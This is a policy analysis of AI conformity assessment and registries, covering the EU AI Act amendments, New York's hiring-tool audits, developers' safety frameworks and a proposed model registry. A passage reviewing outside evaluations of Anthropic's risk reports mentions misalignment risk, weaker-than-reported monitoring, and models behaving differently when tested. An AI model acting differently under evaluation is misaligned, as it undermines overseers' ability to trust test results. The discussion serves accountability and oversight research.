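Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical traits, or infer their emotions. Even their providers can choose internal control if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for those standards. While neither exists, they must use a notified body.

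AI built into other regulated products, such as elevators and medical devices, is assessed under that product's procedure. The amendments make clear that a manufacturer doesn't need a notified body just because it adds a high-risk AI component. If the product's own law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

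| AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric, standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric, standards or common specifications not fully applied | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
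| AI safety component in an elevator or medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires | August 2, 2028 |

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. In an elevator, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, while software that predicts which floor will need a car next would not. The provider decides the intended purpose and could be tempted to describe the door software as a convenience. To prevent this, the law still counts a component if its failure would endanger people, whatever the provider calls it.

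Another change excludes products that need outside assessment only because they might cause radio interference. An AI system in a Wi-Fi speaker doesn't become high-risk merely because the transmitter needs outside testing. This is sensible, since a radio laboratory couldn't usefully assess the AI.

For some large developers, the amendments change who picks the assessor. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office is usually responsible for the outside assessment. The Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which can lose the job immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly, so the amendments adopt only part of the system that made auditors more honest in Gujarat.

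### Late standards and exempt systems

The European Union attributed the postponement mainly to delays in the technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. Orrick's lawyers also call the standards a major challenge that contributed to the delay. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale, which could leave providers of hiring tools three months to use it.

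The later date also exempts more products. A hiring tool on the market on December 2, 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If a single unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A provider could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and sell it for years without a declaration. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but systems for private employers have no such deadline.

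An employer shopping in 2029 may then find two similar tools, one with the CE mark and one without, and both may be legal. An inspector who finds an unmarked tool will have to establish when the provider first sold it and how much its design has changed since, and the provider has most of the evidence.

### What accuracy and oversight mean in a hiring tool

The AI Act's requirements are harder to check than the FCC's limits on radio noise. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", along with robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system.

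It isn't obvious what accuracy means for a hiring tool. The provider could compare the tool's scores with the decisions of experienced recruiters, but then a tool that copies their prejudices would look accurate. It could instead compare the scores with how well people later did their jobs, but this leaves out everyone who was rejected. One provider might report 90% accuracy on the first measure and another 60% on the second, and a customer could not tell from the percentages which tool was better.

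Human oversight is harder still to verify, because it depends on how the customer uses the system. A tester can confirm that a recruiter is able to see why a candidate got a low score and to override it. But a recruiter who has an hour to go through 500 candidates has about seven seconds for each and will rarely override anything. The declaration can therefore be accurate about the software even when the recruiter exercises little real oversight.

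Standards could prescribe how to measure and report accuracy, which would at least make declarations comparable. They are much less likely to set a single pass mark for every kind of job. The AI Act is therefore closer to the ELD rule's "sufficiently tested" than to the FCC's limits, and a false declaration will be as hard to prove as it is under the ELD rule.

### Weekly updates and changes to the underlying model

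A provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition is partly circular, because the provider can only find out whether an update affects compliance by testing the updated tool against the requirements, which is much of the work of a new assessment. A provider that doesn't test can assume that nothing important has changed.

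The exception for planned changes is reasonable for systems that keep learning after sale, because otherwise every small adjustment might need a new declaration. But a provider could describe its plans so broadly that hardly any update would count as unplanned. The FCC's three classes of permissive change are a better model here, because they depend on the measured effect of a change. A similar rule for hiring tools might require the provider to rerun a fixed set of test applications after each update and start a new assessment if the results changed by more than a stated amount.

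For older systems exempt from the rules, the amendments refer to "significant changes in their designs" rather than substantial modification. Orrick treats the two tests as the same. That may be right, but a provider that wants to keep its exemption has reason to argue for whichever reading is looser.

Providers often don't control the most important part of their product. Many build on another developer's general-purpose model, and when that developer replaces the model, the product's scores may change even though the provider hasn't changed its own code. Dozens of separately declared products could also use the same flawed model, just as many ELD brands share hardware.

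The Act deals with this better than the ELD rule. The provider and its supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, and since the 2026 amendments a breach can lead to a fine. When another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and allow access for testing. However, the original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot maker could put this in its terms of use, and a company that built a hiring tool on the chatbot anyway would have to assess the tool with little help.

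### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a trial of self-declared conformity under AI law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. According to the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

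Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, although an independent auditor does the audit. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one may need an audit, and outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

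For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as job seekers might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Some of the 95% of employers without a findable audit report may have broken the law, but others may not use such a tool, may have decided that their tool falls outside the law, or may have hidden the audit deep in their websites. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing document is a violation.

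The published audit results look good but may not be representative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 ratios Wright and colleagues collected were above that threshold. The tools may be that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that the law didn't apply to it and publish nothing.

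Employers have a financial reason to do this. The city can fine them at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. A published audit that suggests discrimination could help rejected candidates or federal officials bring a much more expensive case. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the city can fine an employer for failing to audit and publish, but not for a bad result.

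Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that over 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap does not measure violations. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection of audits. Some companies replaced the old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had finished checking it.

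Many audits also lacked data on candidates' race or sex, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 60 candidates did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 60 were women, the tool advanced 55 of 160 women, or about 34%, and the ratio falls to 0.69. This is an extreme case, but an auditor who excludes the 60 can't rule it out.

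The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

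The 17 are potential violations, and several may concern the same company, so they don't prove that half of the employers broke the law. They do show that reviewing a file takes skill, because both teams had the same public documents and the department could have found what the comptroller found without a laboratory or new legal powers. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools.

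Unlike New York's authorities, European authorities will know whom to ask about an exempted hiring tool, because a provider that exempts its own tool has to register it. But the register won't include a provider that never classifies its tool.

### Do employers gain from a biased tool?

Few employers want to reject good candidates because of their race or sex, and doing so is illegal in most countries. Their interests are therefore much closer to the law's purpose than those of a carrier that pays for false logs.

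Still, most employers wouldn't notice a biased tool. They notice that it saves time, but they see only the people it recommended and never learn how the rejected ones would have done. The candidates it harms usually don't know that software rejected them, let alone how it scored anyone else. A complaint system works poorly here even when complaints reach the right office.

Some employers may also prefer not to test the systems they buy, because a careful test could produce evidence against them, and without one they can say that they trusted the CE mark. This is milder than the collusion between carriers and ELD providers, but in both cases the buyer doesn't report the defect. Credit scoring probably has a similar problem, since a bank notices the loans that go bad but not the safe customers its software rejected.

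### The case for letting providers declare

New York required independent auditors, but only a small group of employers produced audits, and those were incomplete. Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring tool would not automatically work better. Without a standard for how accurate a tool must be, the certificate would mostly replace the provider's opinion with the assessor's.

There are also too few assessors. The AI Act gives certifiers' inexperience as a reason for limiting outside assessment, at least at first, since they are used to judging product safety but have dealt little with the kinds of risk that AI poses. The EU was still setting up its system for designating certifiers when it postponed the rules. Canada's certifiers of truck devices were slow even with a detailed technical specification. A similar pace would leave honest providers of hiring tools waiting for years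 while employers kept using older, exempt software.

The cost of repeated assessments is a stronger argument for internal control than the cost of a single one. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Most providers could afford that once, but software changes often, and a provider that paid €7,500 for every weekly update would spend €390,000 a year. It would either stop improving the tool or hold its changes, including repairs, for a large release. Under internal control, a provider can fix a biased score the day it finds the problem.

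Under NIST's test for when to use self-declaration, it suits hiring tools reasonably well, as long as the authorities find and remove bad ones. An unfair rejection can do serious harm but is rarely fatal, and the law has substantial penalties. It is doubtful, however, that the authorities will detect bad tools.

### National authorities and the AI Office

A national market surveillance authority will supervise the hiring tool if its provider built it on another company's model. If the model's developer sells the tool itself, the AI Office alone will supervise it. The amendments also put the office in charge of AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities keep responsibility for some systems even when one company makes both the model and the system, including systems that run critical infrastructure and systems that courts use.

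Within its jurisdiction, the AI Office can order a company to give the office access to an AI system and explain how the system works. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy records, and bring in outside experts. It can also order the company to keep data that might otherwise disappear, which would have helped in the dispute over Extra Mile's messages. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

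A national authority that suspects a violation by a company that the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, which is a long time if the company updates its product every week.

The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most of the rules on high-risk systems. The limit is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The amendments gave small mid-caps the same protection, so one with a turnover of €150 million now faces a maximum of €4.5 million instead of €15 million. The lower limit keeps a single mistake from destroying a small company, but fines alone will deter dishonest small providers only if the authorities catch a large share of them.

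Finding violations takes staff. The amended law promises the AI Office adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process. Once the office has found a violation, it may recover the cost of its enforcement work from the company responsible, but this doesn't pay for searching. Member states were also late in setting up the national authorities that will supervise most hiring tools.

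### Why some AI systems are easier to check than trucks

A provider usually runs a hiring tool on servers it owns or rents, and customers use the tool over the internet. An authority can therefore test it without buying a device or stopping a truck. An official could open an account as an ordinary employer and submit thousands of invented applications, in pairs that differ only in the candidate's name.

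This kind of test needs many applications. If a tool advanced 25 of 50 applications with men's names and 20 of 50 with women's, the difference could easily be chance, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation if it advanced 500 of 1,000 and 400 of 1,000. Testing 1,000 power supplies would be expensive, but generating 1,000 applications costs almost nothing. Generated applications also avoid the missing data that weakened the New York audits, because the tester knows which name is on each one. However, a model may behave differently when tested than in ordinary use, a limitation that the AI developer Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026).

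High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. With these logs, an investigator could see which version of the system scored a candidate and compare it with the version in the technical file. But someone who applied in January and first suspects discrimination in September may find that the provider legally deleted the logs after six months.

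Removal is also easier. Carriers may need weeks to replace a delisted ELD, but the provider of a hosted hiring tool can switch it off for every customer the same afternoon. Employers can go back to reading applications themselves while they look for a replacement. If the provider corrects the fault instead, every customer gets the fix at once.

All of this depends on the provider's honesty about its own servers. ELD providers host their customers' logs, and some allegedly used that access to alter them. An AI provider could likewise change the model before an inspection and change it back afterward. Depositing a copy of each released version with an independent party, or sealing it so that later changes can be detected, would make this much harder. The advantages also largely disappear when customers download models and run them on their own computers, because the developer then has no logs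 and cannot shut them off.

### What AI developers promise about their own models

The companies that build the most capable models often declare compliance with rules they wrote themselves. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. The companies did not have to report whether they had kept these commitments, and no authority was responsible for checking.

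Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first group. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

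A zero meant that the researchers had not found enough public evidence, not that the company had done nothing. A company with excellent security might have good reason to keep quiet about it, so the 17% probably understates what companies do to protect their models. Some commitments also suited some companies poorly, since not all the companies mainly develop models. As with New York's null compliance, outsiders can count the promises backed by public evidence but can't tell how many of the rest were broken. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

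California has since made some promises of this kind enforceable. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

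SB 53 doesn't require an outside body to confirm any of this, and the developer decides most of what its framework contains. It can leave trade secrets and security details out of the published version, but it must keep the full text for five years and describe, as far as it can, what it removed and why. The result is something like a technical file with a public summary. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.2% of their revenue for a year.

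An early dispute showed how difficult such a framework can be to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. A company that writes its own rule can also offer its own interpretation of it, especially if the wording is vague. An enforcer would have to settle what the framework meant before it could show that the company had broken it.

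### Outside checks on developers' claims

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several sections of these reports, which is equivalent to letting an outsider read the technical file.

The reviews have been substantive. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk of its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, but a reader who sees only a declaration cannot tell whether the evidence in the file is strong enough to support it.

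Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's claim about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

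This was a fairly light review, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models or the monitoring for the review. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But readers can't normally know whether a company has vetoed other outside reviews, so the right to veto makes published reviews less reassuring even if the company never uses it.

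Anthropic changed these terms on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees and dropped its veto over their reports, though it can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

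An evaluator with more access sees more secrets, so more of its report may be redacted. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the report, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help competing developers. That is a legitimate concern, and perhaps a safety concern too, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment where it previously relied on Anthropic's.

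METR's judgment is still useful because it differed from the company's on an important point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and can revise it between reports, whereas a kettle maker can't revise the safety standard between declarations. The August report lists an updated version of the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

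These assessors also depend on the developers' consent. Unlike a market surveillance authority, METR sees only what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show it. The companies chose their assessors, as manufacturers do in most certification schemes. For its November work, however, METR obtained the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

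## Registries of AI systems and models

Outside evaluators can only assess AI that they know exists, and registries are meant to give them that information. In an invented example, a supermarket chain screens job applicants with PickRight, a hiring tool built on Heron, a language model from a developer called Marlow. A registry of AI systems would list PickRight and its purpose, a registry of models would list Heron, and a registry of developers would list Marlow. If PickRight turns women down unfairly, officials need the list of systems to find its maker. If Heron turns out to help people build weapons, they need the list of models. If Marlow is still training its next model, there is no product to list yet, so officials need the list of developers to know whom to call.

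### The EU database of AI systems

Article 49 of the AI Act requires a provider to register itself and its high-risk system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the fields. For PickRight, the provider would enter its own name and contact details, the tool's trade name and purpose, a short description of its data and how it works, whether it is still on sale, and in which countries. The provider would also upload the instructions and the signed declaration of conformity. If a notified body had assessed the system, the provider would add the certificate.

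A job applicant could therefore read the declaration, which shoppers usually can't do for a kettle. But the provider keeps the technical file and doesn't have to enter any test results or name the underlying model. The registry has no separate field for the version, only one for a reference that identifies the system.

Public authorities must also register the high-risk systems they use, with a summary of how each could affect people's rights. Private employers don't have to, so PickRight's entry wouldn't show that the supermarket uses it. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* will also lack most of the older systems that are exempt from the high-risk rules. It will therefore fall well short of the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" promised on its welcome page, which is still marked "POC" (presumably for "proof of concept").

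Most entries will be public, searchable and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. The main exception is AI for law enforcement, migration and border control, which goes into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, these entries also omit the declaration of conformity and the description of the system's data and logic. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, register with national authorities instead.

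Nobody is required to verify the entries. Article 71 puts the Commission in charge of the database and requires it to give providers technical support, but not to check their entries. Under Article 80, which covers providers that have wrongly exempted their own systems, national authorities "may perform appropriate checks" using the database. How often they check will depend on their staff and budgets. The EU's energy-label database also relies on suppliers' own figures, but EU officials can at least open the test documents there.

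The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, pointed out that the 2026 amendments postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but not the fifth, which contains the duty to register. Read literally, the law has required providers to register since August 2, 2026, in a database that doesn't exist yet. However, one of the postponed sections defines high-risk systems, so a provider can reasonably argue that it has nothing to register before December 2027.

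### What providers register when they exempt themselves

A provider that exempts its own system, such as a tool that only sorts job applications by language, must still register it. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty. Industry welcomed the proposal, but IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reports that civil society groups and some legislators criticized it because it could open a loophole in enforcement. Lawmakers shortened the form but kept the duty, a reversal that Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* also describes.

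The final text of Regulation 2026/1744 deletes two of the nine fields: the short summary of why the provider considers its system not to be high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider still enters its name and contact details, those of any representative or other person who files for it, the system's name, purpose and status, and which of the Act's four conditions for exemption it relies on. This last entry can be as short as "narrow procedural task".

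The European Union says in the recitals that the shorter form cuts costs without weakening protection, because national authorities can still ask for the provider's full assessment. The saving looks small, since a provider that has written the assessment can summarize it in a few minutes. An official looking for doubtful exemptions will have to request the assessments one by one, and without the list of countries, an Irish official can't pick out the tools on sale in Ireland.

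Still, the short entry is much better than none, because it gives officials a named company and a claim about its product that they can test. If the company advertises on its website that the language sorter "finds your best candidates", the exemption is probably wrong, and anyone can notice the contradiction.

### China's filings, which officials review first

China has had a registry of algorithms since March 2022. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people, such as news feeds and video apps. The provider files the type of algorithm, its use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching the service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display. The regulator publishes a short description of each algorithm but keeps the self-assessment confidential.

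Generative AI services, such as chatbots, have faced a tougher procedure since August 2023. In practice, a company must pass a review by the regulator's local office and then its national office before offering one to the public. A technical document from February 2024 sets out the required tests. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and when it draws 1,000 at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless ones. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also put their own questions to the models, many about politically sensitive subjects.

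By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed this filing, about 18 a month since the rules took effect. Another 105 applications had gone through a simpler local registration because they used a model that was already on file. Such applications must show users the model's name and filing number, so anyone can see which products share a model.

A Chinese filing therefore gives people more information than a listing on FMCSA's original ELD registry did, since officials have looked at the product. But much of the review concerns political content, and passing it doesn't show that a chatbot gives accurate medical advice. The regulator also doesn't publish how many applications it rejects or how listed services perform later, so outsiders can't tell how well the review achieves even its own aims. The review can also delay companies by months.

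### Governments' lists of their own AI

Public agencies have no competitors and sell nothing, so they have less reason than companies to hide their AI. Their inventories are therefore a useful test of how complete a list can be when the people filling it in have little to gain from omissions.

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. In a December 2023 report, the Government Accountability Office examined the inventories of 23 agencies. Twenty reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as not stating whether a system was planned or already running. Two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

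In February 2024, GAO looked more closely at the Department of Homeland Security, which had listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity in its inventory. Officials told GAO that one of them was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them to the inventory, but it did not confirm that they involved AI.

Missing entries are harder to find than wrong ones, because an auditor needs another source to compare with the list. The Netherlands Court of Audit created one by asking central government organizations which AI systems they used. In October 2024 it reported that 70 organizations had 433 AI systems, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the public algorithm register. Citizens who relied on the register would therefore have missed nearly all of these systems, although most of the omissions were not violations, because registration was not yet a legal duty and many of the systems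 were experiments.

Britain made its register compulsory for government departments in February 2024, with little effect at first. In November, the Guardian reported that no department had added an AI system since then. By January 2025 the register had 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. An earlier National Audit Office survey had found that 32 of the 87 public bodies that answered were already using AI. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because the British rule covers only tools that deal with the public or strongly influence decisions, but this limit alone can't easily explain why the whole government had only 33 records.

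These agencies mostly failed to fill in a form that nobody was checking. A company with a biased hiring tool has the same reasons not to register, and also has a financial one.

An authority can estimate how many entries are missing by comparing the register with a second list. Suppose 100 hiring tools are in the EU database, and a survey of employers turns up 50 tools, of which 20 are in the database. That suggests the database holds about 40% of all tools, so there are about 250 in total (100 / 0.4). The estimate assumes that registered tools are no more likely than others to appear in the survey. Well-known companies are probably more likely both to register and to have customers in the survey, which would make the true total higher than 250.

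### Proposals for a registry of frontier models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed a registry of the most capable models. Developers would give the government confidential information about each large model, such as its size, how they trained it and what it can do. Businesses would be barred from using unregistered models. Registration would be easy at first, because the government's immediate problem was that it didn't know which models existed.

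*AI Model Registries* (2024), by Elliot McKernon, Gwyn Glasser, Deric Cheng and Hadfield, develops this idea further. The registry would collect details of a model's architecture, size, the computing power and data used in training, and the results of safety evaluations. The paper proposes enforcing the duty to register mainly through court orders and by requiring other companies to use only registered models, with fines as a second resort.

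The ELD record partly supports that choice. A software company that could lose its own product would probably check a model registry as carefully as truckers check the ELD list. But the rule works less well if customers want something the registry is supposed to keep out, such as a model without safeguards. Customers could also mistake a listing for approval, as with ELDs.

The more serious objection is that such a registry can turn into a licensing system. If businesses may use only registered models, an official can ban a model by refusing to register it. A government that wants only a list could avoid this by accepting every complete form and handling bans through a separate procedure that requires reasons, sets deadlines and allows an appeal.

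The EU already has a partial model registry. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the test for high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. It must publish an up-to-date list of these models. Officials therefore make their own judgment about the models, which they don't have to do for the hiring tools in the database of systems.

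### New York's register of developers

No American law appears to have required developers to register themselves or their frontier models in early December 2026. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report to the Department of Commerce, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 doesn't require registration. Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

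New York comes closest. Its governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register by that date. The state opened the registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

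Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars certain companies from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. The statement must give every name under which the company does business, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes.

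If the registry of truck logging devices had included these fields, FMCSA could have used the list of owners to find Phoenix ELD's sister devices in an afternoon.

The Act doesn't require the statement to list the company's models, though the state office that runs the register can ask for more information. Developers publish a report on each new frontier model on their own websites, so anyone who wants a complete list has to visit every site, as researchers did for New York City's bias audits. That is manageable for a handful of giant companies. But a smaller company that trains an equally capable model doesn't register, although it must publish a basic report and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

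After notice and a hearing, the office can act against a company that files false information. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to file a required document, and up to $3 million for each later one. On November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

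MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the registered developers will share the office's costs, which California's law doesn't provide for. Sharing costs this way is less of a conflict of interest than a factory in Gujarat paying its own auditor, because a developer can't choose a more lenient office.

The main lists compare as follows:

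| List | What it covers | Who supplies the information | Who checks before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | High-risk AI systems, and systems whose providers exempt them | Providers, and public bodies for their own use | Nobody has to |
| EU list of models with systemic risk | General-purpose models | Developers notify the Commission | The Commission |
| China's generative AI filings | Services open to the public | Providers | Local and national regulators |
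| US federal inventories | Agencies' uses of AI | The agencies | The agencies themselves |
| New York's register | Large frontier developers | The developers | Left to the state office |

### One model entry, field by field

None of these lists combines what went wrong with truck logging devices, radio equipment and Safe Harbor into a single form. An entry for Marlow's invented model might look like this:

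| Field | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Legal identity | Marlow AI Ltd; company number, owners and contacts confirmed by registry staff |
| Version | Heron 2.1, released March 3, 2027; fingerprint of the weights; safety filter version 14 |
| Evidence file | 640 pages, held by Marlow; fingerprint of the file; public summary |
| Status history | Listed March 3; under notice June 10 for missing test results; corrected June 30 |
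| Links | Derived from Heron 2.0; 38 registered models and 400 registered services build on it |
| Expiry date | March 3, 2028 |

The identity check would catch false contact details like those Eken allegedly gave the FCC. Staff would look Marlow up in a company register and call its contacts, which might take a day. The check would be a trivial burden for a large developer. It would raise a privacy problem for an individual who publishes a model as a hobby, but the registry could show that person's name only to officials.

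The fingerprint in the version field would reveal changes that the developer hasn't announced, which a version number on the ELD list can't do. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If Marlow changes even one of Heron's billions of weights, the code will be completely different. The formula is public, like the one for check values in truck logs, but the registry keeps the original code, so Marlow can't hide a change by calculating a new one.

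A fingerprint shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters. It also doesn't show which file is running on Marlow's servers. To check that, an inspector would have to go there, or put the same questions to the registered version and the public service and compare the answers. Marlow can also change how Heron behaves without touching the weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or its safety filter, so the registry entry has to cover those too. Even if Marlow adjusts them every day, software can log the small changes, and staff need to review only those that shift the results of a fixed set of tests.

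The evidence file would replace the ELD rule's vague "sufficiently tested" with test results. A reviewer could judge whether the results support Marlow's claims, as METR did with Anthropic's reports. If developers register 50 frontier models a year and two reviewers spend two weeks on each, the reviews would take 200 weeks of work, or four to five full-time staff. Reviewing 20,000 hiring tools and other AI systems the same way would take about 1,800 people. So a government can review every frontier model before listing it, but can only check a sample of the other systems.

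Reviewers would also struggle to compare Marlow's tests with a rival's. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the AI Act had appeared, on quality management, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. A collection of files on what the most capable models can do would also attract thieves, so it is safer for Marlow to keep its file and deposit only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. An inspector could then use the fingerprint to detect whether Marlow had changed the file.

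The status history would show customers that a product is under notice, which the ELD list doesn't do. It would also show that a product had left the list and come back, as DSGELOGS did. Entries in the EU database need only give a system's current status. But customers may leave a developer as soon as they see "under notice", even if it turns out to have done nothing wrong. The entry should therefore give the reason for the notice, because a missing document is much less alarming than a failed safety test. A public history will still have gaps. New York, for example, exempts developers' incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2028.

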